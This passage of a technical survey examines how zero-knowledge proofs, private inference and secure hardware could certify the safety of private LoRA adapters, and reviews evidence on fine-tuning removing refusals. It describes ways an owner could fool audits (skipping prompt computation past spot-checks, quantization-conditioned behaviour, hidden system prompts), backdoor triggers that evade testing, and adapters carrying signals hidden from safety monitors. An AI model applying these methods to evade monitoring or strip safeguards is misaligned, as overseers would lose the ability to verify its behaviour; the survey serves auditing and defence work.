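4. The owner proves that the committed entries and mask give the same result.

For example, if the owner committed to the entries (3, 8) but entered (3, 9), the two results differ by the second weight. They agree only if that weight is 0, which has probability 1/p in a field of size p. The mask keeps the opened number from revealing anything about the adapter. The check is simplest if the commitment and the secret sharing use the same prime field. Many private-inference systems work modulo 2⁶⁴, so they would need an extra conversion.

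The number of attempts still needs to be limited when the questions are hidden. An owner who learns only whether each adapter passed can try many versions and keep one that passes by chance. The auditor would then be judging that version on the same questions used to select it.

### Cheaper checks for public models

Two proposals from 2026 add verification to private inference with very little extra computation. Both assume the model's weights are public, so they suit the base model better than a private adapter.

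*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol that lets a client use two servers for inference. Either server may cheat, but the two must not collude. Neither server learns the client's questions, and the client can check the answer. The protocol is about 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, and the servers do no more work than ordinary inference requires. For Llama 2-70B, the client stores 179 MB instead of 140 GB.

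The protocol is fast largely because it does not keep the weights secret from the servers. In an audit, it would hide the questions from both servers, but both would have to know the adapter. The client also relies on information that the model's owner publishes for checking answers. According to *Maverick*, whoever prepares this information must not collude with the server doing the computation. That assumption is reasonable when the client distrusts only the hosting company, but not when the adapter's owner is being audited, because the owner would be preparing the check on its own adapter. *Maverick* also describes a system, MOSAIC, that hides the weights from the servers but does not verify their results.

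Pal and colleagues add a check on the provider's computation to an existing private-inference method. The user inserts three extra tokens, called sentinels, at random positions in the prompt. The attention settings keep the sentinels separate from the rest of the text, and the user already knows the correct output for them. The provider can't tell which tokens are sentinels, so it has to process every token honestly to be sure of passing the check. The method hides the prompt from the provider but doesn't hide the weights from the user.

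The sentinels detect a substituted model very well. Running the same model on different batches changed their outputs by at most 10.9 on Pal and colleagues' scale, whereas a single step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471. However, a provider that leaves out one random token from a 128-token prompt with three sentinels escapes detection 98% of the time. A stronger version also adds one of 100 noise patterns to the tokens and checks that the pattern is recognisable in the output. A provider that skips tokens then has at most a 1% chance of passing. The check recognises the noise correctly only about 99% of the time at each token, so if errors were independent and the user rejected any mismatch, an honest provider would pass on 128 tokens only 28% of the time.

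Built on SIGMA, this method took 22.1 seconds per pass for Llama-2-7B, compared with 369.7 seconds for a zkLLM proof. But the newest provers, Sable and FlashProve, take less time per token than this method, even for much larger models, and give a far stronger guarantee. This method also assumes that the parties don't all collude.

To use sentinels on a private adapter, the auditor would need to know the adapted model's correct outputs for them. The owner could prove the model's outputs on a large collection of short sequences once, in zero knowledge, and the auditor could then secretly pick sentinels from the collection. But the auditor would have thousands of exact outputs it could use to copy the adapter.

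Secure hardware avoids most of this work if both parties trust its maker. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, ran a private adapter on a public base model inside a protected area of an Intel processor. The adapter's owner and the client each checked the software before sending their secrets. The service took only about 1% longer than running the model directly, but both runs were inside the protected area, so this figure excludes the slowdown from the hardware protection. Li, Ma and Yan also had to accept a cloud machine whose security components were reported as out of date.

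### Sharing the work of making a proof

A phone can't prove a safety score alone, and a rented server that made the proof would see the adapter. The phone can avoid both problems by using secret sharing to split the adapter among several servers, which jointly produce one ordinary zero-knowledge proof. Ozdemir and Boneh introduced these collaborative proofs in *Experimenting with Collaborative zk-SNARKs* (2022).

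Much of a prover's work consists of weighted sums, which servers can compute on shares without exchanging messages. In the earlier 2 × 2 example, the owner had to send the polynomial (25 + z)(8 + 2z), where the first factor came from the public matrix W and the second from the secret X. If two servers hold 3 + z and 5 + z as shares of the second factor, they can compute

(25 + z)(3 + z) = 75 + 28z + z²

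(25 + z)(5 + z) = 125 + 30z + z²

separately. The sum is 200 + 58z + 2z², which is 6 + 58z + 2z² modulo 97, as before. Pedersen commitments add up in the same way, so each server can commit to its own shares. Only products of two secrets, such as those with B and A, need triples.

This keeps the overhead of joint proving low. On a 3 Gb/s link, Ozdemir and Boneh found that joint proving took about as long as proving on a single machine if only a minority of the servers may cheat, and about twice as long if all but one may cheat. They did not test language models. If the same ratios held for zkLLMPoT, a joint proof for a 512-token question on a 1.1-billion-parameter model would take between one and two minutes. The fastest provers, Sable and FlashProve, would be harder to split across servers because they rely on hash functions, and the hashes of two shares don't add up to the hash of the whole.

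But before the servers can prove a forward pass, they need shares of every activation in it. The phone could run the model itself and send them shares of the results. A pass of 512 tokens through a model with 1 billion weights has roughly 600 million intermediate values, if we scale down from Sable's figures. With zkLLMPoT's 255-bit prime, each share takes 32 bytes, so the phone would have to upload about 19 GB per question.

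The phone could instead share only the adapter and let the servers compute the activations together. An adapter with 4.19 million weights, the size that Sui and colleagues trained for each user, takes 134 MB per server, and their eight-number version takes 256 bytes. The servers would then have to run private inference for every question, which requires the gigabytes of messages described above. They would also have to round exactly as the proof requires, but some private-inference protocols allow errors in the last digit to save time.

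A norm bound suits this approach much better. Checking it involves no forward pass, so the phone can compute the few intermediate values itself and share them along with the adapter.

The phone's user has to trust the servers not to pool their shares. Two of the three servers could reconstruct the adapter by colluding in the version that tolerates a cheating minority, while all of them would have to collude in the slower version. The auditor doesn't need to trust any of the servers, because they can't produce a valid proof of a false score even if they all cheat.

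## Security analyses of leaks, errors and mismatched models

The theorems behind these proofs rule out false scores only if the equations have no loopholes and the software follows them exactly. The theorems also apply to an integer model, which can behave differently from the model people use. Analysts have found problems in all these areas, and also leaks that grow with every proof.

### Equations that accept wrong answers

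Cryptographers call a set of equations underconstrained if a wrong answer can satisfy it. zkSecurity, which publishes research on such flaws, gives the example of checking that a hidden value x is a bit. The equation x(1 − x) = 0 accepts exactly 0 and 1. The equation x = 0 stops every cheater but also rejects an honest prover whose bit is 1. With no equation, a cheater can use any number.

Sable needs this check when the prover selects one entry of a hidden row by giving the bits of that entry's address. If the row is (5, 9), its extension is 5 + 4b, where b is the address bit. Setting b to 0 or 1 selects a real entry, but b = 2 gives 13, which is not in the row.

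Wrap-around errors can be harder to spot. To normalize a vector, Sable multiplies or divides its sum of squares by a power of two to bring it between 16,384 and 65,535. A sum of 130,050 should be divided by 4, but Solberg points out that a cheater could multiply it by 2¹⁴ instead. The result, 2,130,739,200, exceeds Sable's prime by 32,767, so it wraps around to 32,767, which is in the permitted range. The cheater could then treat the vector as about 255 times shorter than it is. Sable prevents this with one extra lookup, which allows multiplication only when the sum is below 65,536.

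Lookups also fail once they outnumber the field's elements. In a model with about 33 billion weights, a text of a few hundred tokens requires more lookups than that, so even short tests require splitting the lookups into groups.

The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the auditor's random numbers with hashes. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed in 2025 that this can be unsafe for a standard protocol that proves a computation layer by layer with sumcheck. For any hash function, they could design a circuit for which the protocol accepted a proof of a false result. They could also replace an ordinary circuit with one that computes the same function but allows forgeries.

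Their attack depends on choosing the circuit, and in zkLLMPoT the owner writes it. An auditor should therefore build the circuit independently, using the base model's public architecture. Testing the owner's circuit for correct outputs would not be enough, since a circuit that allows forgeries can pass the same tests.

### Bugs in the software

In April 2026, Google's Quantum AI group published a zero-knowledge proof that it had an efficient quantum circuit for breaking elliptic-curve keys, without revealing the circuit. Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits produced a proof of a better result by exploiting memory-safety and logic bugs in Google's Rust code, without any advance in quantum computing (*We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). Google fixed the code, and Google's scientific result still stands.

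Trail of Bits announced its forgery, but an adapter's owner who forged a certificate would have a strong reason to keep it secret. Nobody else can inspect the adapter, so the forged certificate could remain in use until someone found the bug that made it possible.

FlashProve's developers responded to this risk with machine-checked proofs in Lean, which cover the protocol and the slow checker but not the fast checker or the program that makes the proofs. Pogorelec reports that the developers also don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Someone has to read the Lean statements and decide whether they express the intended guarantee. Dalal says this can mean auditing about a thousand lines for a full cryptographic protocol, but he found it much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand. The Lean work also exposed an overstated zero-knowledge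 claim about the team's own protocol.

Lean's kernel, the program that checks each proof, has had flaws too. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), links to two August 2026 reports on them in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and one command rechecks a proof with all of them. Claude wrote one of these kernels under close human supervision and proved that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. An auditor could easily recheck FlashProve's proofs with these kernels.

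Rechecking a proof does not help if it proves the wrong theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-generated Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that often nobody has done them systematically. This applies here because Dalal's team used Claude to write its proofs.

Extending proofs to the running code is difficult but possible. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's unmodified machine code. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. The same approach might work for FlashProve's C++ checker. FlashProve's prover would be harder to verify because it also runs on a GPU. For new proof systems, Lean's *ArkLib* gives developers machine-checked versions of standard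 parts such as sumcheck.

### Leaks that grow with every proof

Each Sable proof reveals a little more about the weights. The error-correcting code expands a column of 2²³ weights into 2²⁴ numbers, stored in groups of four. Any half of those numbers determines the whole column. Every proof opens 153 random groups, so after T proofs an observer has seen an expected fraction

1 − e^(−153T/2²²)

of the groups. This reaches one half at about 19,000 proofs, or 38 tests of 500 conversations each. A private adapter, with far fewer weights, could be exposed in a single test.

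FlashProve hides the weights, but according to Solberg, one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, which gives the limit of about 16 million requests. Hiding commitments of this type usually mix a fixed supply of random numbers into the encoded weights, and each proof uses up part of that supply.

The limit hardly matters for testing. A test of 500 conversations takes 21 batches, so one commitment covers more than 32,000 tests. The limit matters more if the owner also proves the replies it sends to users. A service with a million requests a day would use up a commitment in about 16 days if it proved every reply in full batches, and in less than a day if it proved them one at a time.

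Song designed FlashProve-Next's commitment to be reusable for any number of proofs. The opened parts of the encoded weights stay inside the zero-knowledge proof, so the verifier never sees them and can't accumulate them across proofs.

### When the owner can't make a proof

Sable's integer model has no defined output for some inputs. For example, if the input to an activation function is too large for its lookup table, an honest prover has to stop. Whether this happens depends on the hidden weights, so a missing proof can reveal something about them even if every completed proof is zero-knowledge.

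Song argues that any failure rate above zero eventually leaks information. Suppose one possible adapter causes a failure on one request in 10,000 and another never does. If the provider is using the first, an auditor who sends 10,000 requests has a 63% chance of seeing a failure, which rules out the second. An auditor who knows which inputs produce extreme values could learn this faster. Song therefore requires that failures, proof sizes and delivery times not depend on secrets. Song also aims for an honest provider to fail on at most about one reply in a million, even when users send adversarial prompts.

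A dishonest owner could also blame an arithmetic failure whenever the model gave a harmful answer. If the weights are public, anyone can rerun the integer model and check whether a value really went out of range, but an auditor can't do that with a private adapter.

If one missing proof failed the whole test, honest owners would sometimes fail. For example, if one conversation in 10,000 can't be proved, a test of 500 has about a 5% chance of including at least one. The auditor could instead count a missing proof as one failed question and allow one failure in the test. Showing a failure rate below 1% would then take 473 questions instead of 299.

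### How closely the integer model matches the original

Both Solberg and FlashProve's developers measured how often the integer model's most likely next token differed from that of the original 16-bit model.

| System and model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary text | Same top token at 86.3% of positions; perplexity 8.3% higher |
| Sable, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | Within 1.6 points of the original |
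| Sable, the same two models | GSM8K, school maths problems | Within 1.7 points of the original |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | Two sets of ordinary text | Different top token at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions |

Many of these differences are probably harmless, since ordinary text often allows several almost equally likely words. The small changes in benchmark scores support this, although Solberg measured them on different models from the one with 86.3% agreement. The Qwen3 models also used a better way of rounding attention values, which removed 53% of the increase in perplexity for the smaller model and 23% for the larger one. FlashProve did not run a task benchmark.

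A 1.6-point difference is small for a knowledge test but large for a safety claim. If an owner has proved that its integer model fails on less than 1% of questions, a change of that size could more than double the failure rate. Nobody has tested these systems' integer models on refusals, so the actual change could be much smaller or larger.

Near-ties are a particular problem for refusals, because the first token of a reply can determine the rest of it. Suppose the original model gives a 51% probability to a token that begins a refusal and 49% to one that begins a harmful answer. A change of just over 0.04 in the difference between their logits is enough to reverse the order. With greedy decoding, the model goes from always refusing that question to always answering it, while with random sampling the same change lowers the refusal rate by only about a percentage point.

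An auditor could guard against this by requiring the logit of each refusal's first token to exceed every other token's by a set margin. Sable's greedy check already proves that the chosen token's logit is at least as high as every other. Its logits are in units of 1/256, so requiring a margin of 0.5 means subtracting 128 in the same check. The first token would then stay the same unless the format change reduced its lead over another token by more than 0.5.

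### Why a safety score may not carry over

Research on quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, gives mixed evidence about safety. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong, Duan and colleagues found that 4-bit models largely kept the trustworthiness of the originals, while 3-bit models often lost much of it. This suggests that a careful 8-bit conversion will usually preserve most of a model's behaviour.

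Training meant to remove knowledge is less robust. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., also 2024) tested models trained to forget selected material. When the training was also designed to preserve the models' usefulness, they retained an average of 21% of the material at full precision but 83% after conversion to 4 bits. An adapter that makes a model forget dangerous information could therefore pass a test in one format and fail it in another.

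An owner can also create a mismatch deliberately. Egashira and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, another 2024 paper, that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once quantized. This is possible because many sets of full-precision weights round to the same quantized model. An owner who wanted to cheat the test would need the opposite, a safe integer model for the test and a harmful floating-point model for users. The same many-to-one rounding may make that possible, but their experiments did not test it.

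Merging an adapter into a 4-bit base model can round away the adapter's changes. For example, if weights are multiples of 0.01, a change from 0.03 to 0.033 rounds back to 0.03. An owner could then certify what is really the unmodified base model and serve the active adapter in floating point, unless the auditor requires separate, higher-precision commitments to the adapter matrices B and A.

The simplest way to avoid a mismatch is to serve the integer model that passed the test, as Sable is meant to do. FlashProve-Next instead spot-checks the floating-point program that already runs. Because every check starts from recorded inputs, rounding errors don't build up across layers. In tests on five models, Song found no false rejections among 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication and 1.96 million rows of other operations.

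However, these local checks can miss a large change to the computation as a whole. Song describes a trick in which the provider sets the prompt's internal values to zero after layer 6 of an 80-layer model. This skips 92% of the work on the prompt. But the later operations are consistent with the zeros, so only about 4% of the computation counts as wrong, well below FlashProve-Next's default threshold of 50%.

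Song excludes this trick from the system's guarantee because it would require a special program whose only use is to pass the checks. An owner trying to pass a safety test might have a reason to write one, since the skipped prompt contains the harmful question. Song has not measured how the trick affects replies.

### Linking the certificate to the running adapter

A certificate identifies the commitment to the tested adapter but does not show which adapter a server or phone later uses. Pogorelec notes that outside evaluators already have this problem with hosted models.

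As in the design of South and colleagues, the owner can prove replies against the commitment named in the certificate. The proof shows that the certified model would have produced the reply, which is what the user needs to know, but not which program first produced it. Razzaq lists enforcement by regulators among the uses Anthropic proposes for FlashProve, since such proofs could show that a company serves only approved models.

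Proving every reply takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model, but users or regulators could instead demand proofs for a random sample of replies after they have been sent. Proving 1 reply in 100 would nearly double the total computing time. An owner who used an uncertified adapter for 1,000 replies would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of escaping detection, while one who used it for a single reply would have a 99% chance.

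The proofs also need to cover the system prompt, the instructions the owner adds to users' messages. Otherwise, an owner could keep the certified adapter but add a hidden prompt that encourages harmful answers. Solberg requires the client to receive the whole token sequence, including any system prompt, and rejects any proof that hides the start of the sequence. FlashProve-Next lets the provider keep the prompt secret but fixes it in the same commitment as the weights. A safety certificate tied to that commitment would cover both the adapter and the prompt.

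When a FlashProve commitment runs out, the owner must publish a new one and either prove that it contains the same adapter or repeat the safety test.

If a phone can't make these proofs, attested hardware could instead sign a statement of which adapter it loaded. Users would then have to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware and the chip's resistance to physical leaks.

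## Behavioural experiments on what a score or a distance says about safety

If every proof is sound and the server runs the adapter the owner certified, the auditor knows the adapter's true test score or its true distance from the base model. Experiments suggest that distance alone predicts little about safety, because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals with a very small change to the weights. A test score is more informative, but mainly about requests like those in the test. Neither number rules out a hidden trigger.

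### How far the weights move when refusals disappear

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, according to *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Peng, Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024). Before fine-tuning, the model complied with 0.2% of 520 harmful requests. It complied with 85.2% after training on ten harmful examples and 95.4% after training on 100. When the 100 harmful examples were mixed with 100 safe ones, the rate stayed at 0.2%.

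As the experiments of Guo and colleagues showed, the training data doesn't have to be harmful. *Skin-Deep* (2026) gives the share of harmful requests that models complied with after LoRA training on a few harmless examples:

| Model | Before | 5 examples | 10 examples | 25 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 4% | 80% | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
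| Qwen-2.5-3B | 4% | 2% | 94% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

These rates are higher than those Guo and colleagues found, so they probably depend on the examples and the judge. They are still worrying for personal adapters, because a phone could easily train one on 25 of its owner's messages.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, measured the size of the weight change as well as the loss of refusals. They used several methods to train rank-16 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples. The norm in the table is the Frobenius norm of BA, averaged over the adapted matrices.

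| Training | Norm per matrix | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 92–96% |
| One pass over the examples | 0.20 | 20% or less |
| Five passes | 0.61–0.62 | 0% |
| With a penalty that spreads the change over all 16 directions | 0.23 | 0–2% |
| Removing the two largest directions every 25 steps | 0.22 | 2–6% in two of three runs |

A change of 0.2 is about 0.25% of the norm of a typical base matrix of width 4,096. Limiting the largest singular value instead would help little, because the change in the fourth row is spread so evenly that its largest singular value is only about 0.06. None of these attackers tried to minimise the norm, so an owner who knew the limit might succeed with a smaller change.

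Low-rank changes are also enough to suppress refusals. After short training runs that adapted only the attention matrices, Lee and colleagues deleted the two largest singular directions of the change to each matrix. Refusal rates returned to between 76% and 100% on four models. Deleting two random directions never brought the rates above 26%, although this also removed less of the change.

An adapter can undo a model's safeguards by changing a single layer. When Lee and colleagues let the attacker train only the last layer, four of six models refused at most 13% of harmful requests afterwards. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports undoing the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in as few as 70 training steps with LoRA on one layer. Adapting only the last layers tightens the worst-case bound on the outputs, as shown in the theory of norm bounds, but it doesn't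 prevent this kind of attack.

### Random changes and trained changes

Much larger changes are harmless if their direction is random. Peng and colleagues added random changes to four open models and found that each stayed as safe as before within a region they call the safety basin. Beyond its edge, safety collapsed almost at once. *AsFT* (2025) formally defines the basin as the region where the attack success rate stays below a threshold as the weights move along two random directions. This definition does not cover directions that someone has chosen.

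Chen and colleagues showed with 99% confidence that adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight of Qwen2.5-7B causes no loss of safety on their benchmark in over 90% of directions. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, such noise has a norm of about 41. The trained changes that removed refusals from Llama-3.1-8B had norms about 200 times smaller, a gap far too large to be explained by the differences between the two models.

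This happens because a matrix of this width has 16.8 million independent directions, and a random change spreads thinly over all of them. Training concentrates the whole change in the few directions that affect refusals. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, safety collapsed even at the smallest step they tried.

In 2024, Wei and colleagues located sparse and low-rank regions of the weights that matter for safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports, in its review of earlier work, that freezing such regions during fine-tuning does not preserve safety. Fine-tuning can apparently still weaken safety by changing other weights.

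### Adapters of the same size that behave differently

An auditor could set the norm limit by measuring some harmless adapters. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) is the best available test of this idea. Paul made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a phone. Ten were ordinary adapters trained on good responses. Eight were trained for 50 to 2,000 steps to prefer harmful responses, and six were trained to prefer unhelpful ones. Most of the rest came from a method that writes a chosen behaviour directly into the weights.

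On 330 harmful instructions, the adapters trained towards harm complied 26.6% of the time on average, compared with 11.2% for the ordinary ones. Among the harmful adapters, those with larger norms gave more harmful answers, with a rank correlation of about 0.99. An auditor who already knows how an owner trained a harmful adapter can therefore learn a lot from its norm about how harmful it is.

But the auditor usually doesn't know this and can't learn it from the norm. Adapters trained towards harm had practically the same norms as adapters trained towards unhelpfulness for the same number of steps. In a pilot study, the adapter trained most towards harm behaved least like the ordinary adapters, but its average norm was within 4% of their average. If the ordinary adapters had passed a limit on the norm, that one probably would have too.

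The direction of the change is more informative. Paul trained a classifier on several properties of the weight changes, mainly their directions, and it separated harmful from ordinary adapters without error on 11 test cases. It failed completely on adapters made by the direct-writing method, scoring all of them as healthier than any adapter from the method it was trained on. The direct-writing adapters produced only gibberish, so the failure may be less serious than it looks. Still, an owner who wants to pass such a check can choose a training method the auditor hasn't seen.

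### Restricting the direction of the change

If direction matters more than size, an auditor might require the adapter to avoid dangerous directions. Safe LoRA (2024) estimates these by comparing a model's weights before and after safety training. It then projects the adapter's change onto the directions associated with alignment, but only where the projected change differs enough from the original, as *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains. Among later methods, SaLoRA preserves the model's activations on safety prompts, and *AsFT* keeps each training step in line with the safety directions. *CSULoRA* (2026) shrinks parts of the finished adapter based on their overlap with those directions.

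Such methods preserve refusals in many tests. *RefusalGuard* kept models refusing after training on ten harmful examples that made ordinary LoRA models stop refusing, but it made the models somewhat less useful. Lee and colleagues tested how much of the benefit comes from the direction of each change by comparing a projection in the style of Safe LoRA with shrinking the change to the same size. Both left between 8% and 17% of the original norm.

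| Attack on Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals, no repair | After projection | After shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All matrix types, five passes | 0% | 88–96% | 48–78% |
| Attention matrices only, three passes | 0% | 80–94% | 28–70% |
| Change spread over all 16 directions | 0% | 94–98% | 94–98% |
| Two largest directions removed in training | 2–6% | 92–94% | 92–94% |

Projection clearly beat shrinking against the two ordinary attacks, so the directions carry information about safety. In the last two rows, shrinking alone did as well as projection.

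The results from shrinking adapters are also the best evidence in favour of a norm bound. The spread-out attack had a norm of 0.23 per matrix, and refusals returned once the norm fell to about 0.02, or 8% of its original value. A limit of 0.02 would have stopped this adapter. But the attacker had not trained under that limit, and Lee and colleagues did not measure how much a harmless adapter could learn within it.

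They also didn't design an attack against the projection itself, though their results for layer freezing suggest that one is needed. When five of 100 training examples were harmful, freezing the first 18 of Llama's 32 layers led the model to refuse 74% to 92% of harmful requests, compared with at most 10% without freezing. With 15 harmful examples, the refusal rate fell to between 8% and 14%, and with 100 it was essentially zero. The training had moved the damage into the layers it could still change. This kind of restriction protects an owner whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but an owner who chooses the data can get around it by including more.

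An owner could prove some of these restrictions with little computation. Anyone can tell from the shapes of the committed matrices which layers have adapters. If the models before and after safety training are both public, anyone can also compute the directions associated with alignment, and the owner can prove that the adapter uses only a chosen set of them. It is harder to know whether those directions are the right ones. *CSULoRA* acknowledges that its estimate may be noisy, incomplete or mixed up with directions unrelated to safety.

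### What one test score predicts about other tests

A test score measures behaviour directly, so an adapter that no longer refuses harmful requests will normally fail. Results are also fairly consistent across similar tests. *RefusalGuard* compared several training methods on three collections of harmful requests (AdvBench, DirectHarm4 and JailbreakBench) and found much the same pattern on each.

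The scoring method makes a larger difference. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 replies both by searching for refusal phrases and with Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 replies (about 11%). In 92% of the disagreements, the reply contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. For example, when the attacker could train only the last layer of Qwen2.5-14B, the model refused at most 10% of harmful requests, but Llama Guard rated at most 3% of its replies unsafe. An auditor could call this adapter badly broken or almost harmless, depending on the scoring method. The loss on a fixed refusal, which zkLLMPoT proposes as a safety score, is closer to counting refusal phrases than to judging the content of a reply.

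Automated judges sometimes flag harmless replies and miss harmful ones. Some of Paul's adapters produced meaningless repetition, and a small version of Llama Guard rated 99.4% of these replies unsafe. GPT-4o rated none of 300 such replies harmful. Paul also found two replies that Llama Guard missed, both from the adapter with the most training towards harm. They refused the request and then offered related help towards the same goal.

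A safety score also gives little information about harms outside the test. The adapters that Paul trained to be unhelpful complied with 15.3% of harmful instructions, about 4 percentage points more than the ordinary adapters did. A test of harmful requests doesn't measure unhelpfulness, so these adapters would have passed one with a 20% compliance limit.

Changes to the system prompt can matter as much as changes to the weights. Peng and colleagues scored each model by the average safety of models with nearby weights, on a scale where 100 is best. Removing the default system prompt lowered one Mistral model's score from 74 to 21, but Llama-2-7B-chat's only from 85 to 81. The auditor therefore needs a separate test for each system prompt the owner may use.

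Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, are hard to reuse from one adapter to the next. Peng and colleagues found that a slight random change to a model's weights could make existing jailbreaks much less effective, because their designers had tuned them to the exact original weights. An adapter also changes the weights. An auditor who tests it with jailbreaks made for the base model may therefore get a reassuring result, while an attacker who tunes new prompts against the adapted model succeeds. A proper test would require the auditor to develop jailbreaks by querying the adapted model itself. The final prompts would then depend on the model's earlier answers, so the usual statistics for random samples would not apply.

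The benchmarks in these experiments consist mostly of single requests in English. They provide no evidence that a score carries over to other languages or to long conversations, in which a user can gradually lead up to a harmful request. An auditor who wants a claim about Swahili or 50-turn conversations has to include them in the test.

### Hidden triggers

Random test questions will almost never include a secret trigger that an owner has trained into an adapter. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proved that in some cases no efficient test can find such a trigger.

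Their first construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature on a message, but anyone can check it. A malicious trainer builds such a check into a classifier. If one part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, the classifier gives whatever answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the honest version. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two versions differ. The theorem covers testers who can only send inputs and read outputs, which is roughly the position of an auditor with proven test scores. It assumes that secure signatures exist, as nearly all internet security does.

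The second construction hides the trigger even from someone who can read all the weights and the training data. It works only for a simpler kind of model that learns from random features of its input. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. This is another reason not to let the owner choose the seed in a proof of training, because the owner could prove that every training step was correct and still plant a trigger.

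Neither result shows that a LoRA adapter can hold an undetectable trigger. The signature construction adds a new component to the model, whereas a proof about an adapter fixes the architecture. It is unclear whether low-rank changes could make a transformer check signatures. However, an owner doesn't need an undetectable trigger to pass a test of a few hundred random questions, since an ordinary rare phrase would be enough.

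Later work has mostly strengthened the negative results. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) cites a 2026 construction by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa that is statistically undetectable, meaning that even unlimited computing power would not reveal the trigger. It also cites two others from 2026, one aimed at modern neural networks. In the most hopeful reply, Goldwasser and three colleagues showed in 2025 that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it.

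### ServeGuard's limit on hidden channels

Dahlem and Vieira also don't rely on detection. Their system, ServeGuard, lets an owner prove in zero knowledge that an adapter can't use one kind of hidden signal. It assumes that a safety monitor reads the model's internal activations through a public matrix M, so for an activation vector x the monitor receives only Mx. Some changes to x leave Mx the same, so an adapter that reads those changes could respond to a signal that the monitor can't detect.

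To rule this out, the owner trains the adapter so that its first matrix has the form

A = CM

for some matrix C. Then Ax = C(Mx), so the adapter can read only what the monitor sees. For example, let M be the single row (1, 1, 0), so that the monitor sees the sum of the first two entries of x. If A is (2, 2, 0), it equals 2M and passes. If A is (2, 2, 1), no C works. The input (0, 0, 5) then leaves the monitor at zero, but the adapter reads a 5.

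Since M comes from the public base model, the auditor can compute it, and the owner has to prove only one matrix identity. For one layer of GPT-2, the proof takes 48 seconds including the commitment, and checking it takes 0.35 seconds. A proof for all 12 layers takes just over nine minutes. The restriction only slightly reduces ordinary performance. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, adapters that could read only a quarter of the activation space kept 98% to 99% of the benefit of unrestricted ones on two instruction-following datasets.

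A norm bound doesn't provide the same protection. Dahlem and Vieira built an adapter with a hidden channel and checked it against limits on norm, rank and sparsity that would accept an honest adapter of the same norm and rank. The adapter passed all of them but failed the ServeGuard check. Looking for suspicious use of the blind directions doesn't work either. In GPT-2, the monitor of one attention head is blind to 640 of 768 dimensions, and an honest adapter had 88% of its norm in those dimensions, compared with 91% for a random one.

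The guarantee is exact, but it has several conditions:

- The base model must be public, and the monitor must actually be in use and watch something relevant to safety.
- The published proofs cover only the value matrices in attention, which determine what information a layer passes on. An adapter that also changes other matrices could carry a signal there.
- Each monitor in the tests watches a single attention head. Covering several heads at once is possible in theory, but Dahlem and Vieira haven't tested it end to end.
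- The owner publishes B and hides only A and C. The mathematical guarantee holds for any B, so an owner could in principle hide B as well, but that would take a different implementation.

ServeGuard's most important limitation is that it doesn't prevent triggers that are visible to the monitor. Dahlem and Vieira demonstrate this with a rank-1 adapter that passes every check but changes the output seven times as much on a trigger prompt as on other prompts. The adapter uses only visible information, so the monitor would have to detect the trigger there. ServeGuard therefore provably limits one class of hidden channel but doesn't solve the problem raised by the theorem about undetectable triggers.

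### Combining a score with a distance

The score is a better guide to behaviour than the distance. A norm limit of 0.25 per matrix would have accepted several of the adapters that removed nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals, but a test of even 20 harmful requests would have caught them. Requiring both proofs helps somewhat, because the norm limit rules out very large changes, whose effects outside the test are hard to predict. However, an adapter that misbehaves only on a rare trigger can still pass both.

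A theorem does connect the two quantities. Chen and colleagues take a model, add random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, and let p be its average score on a safety test. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a total distance d, the average score of the new model under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

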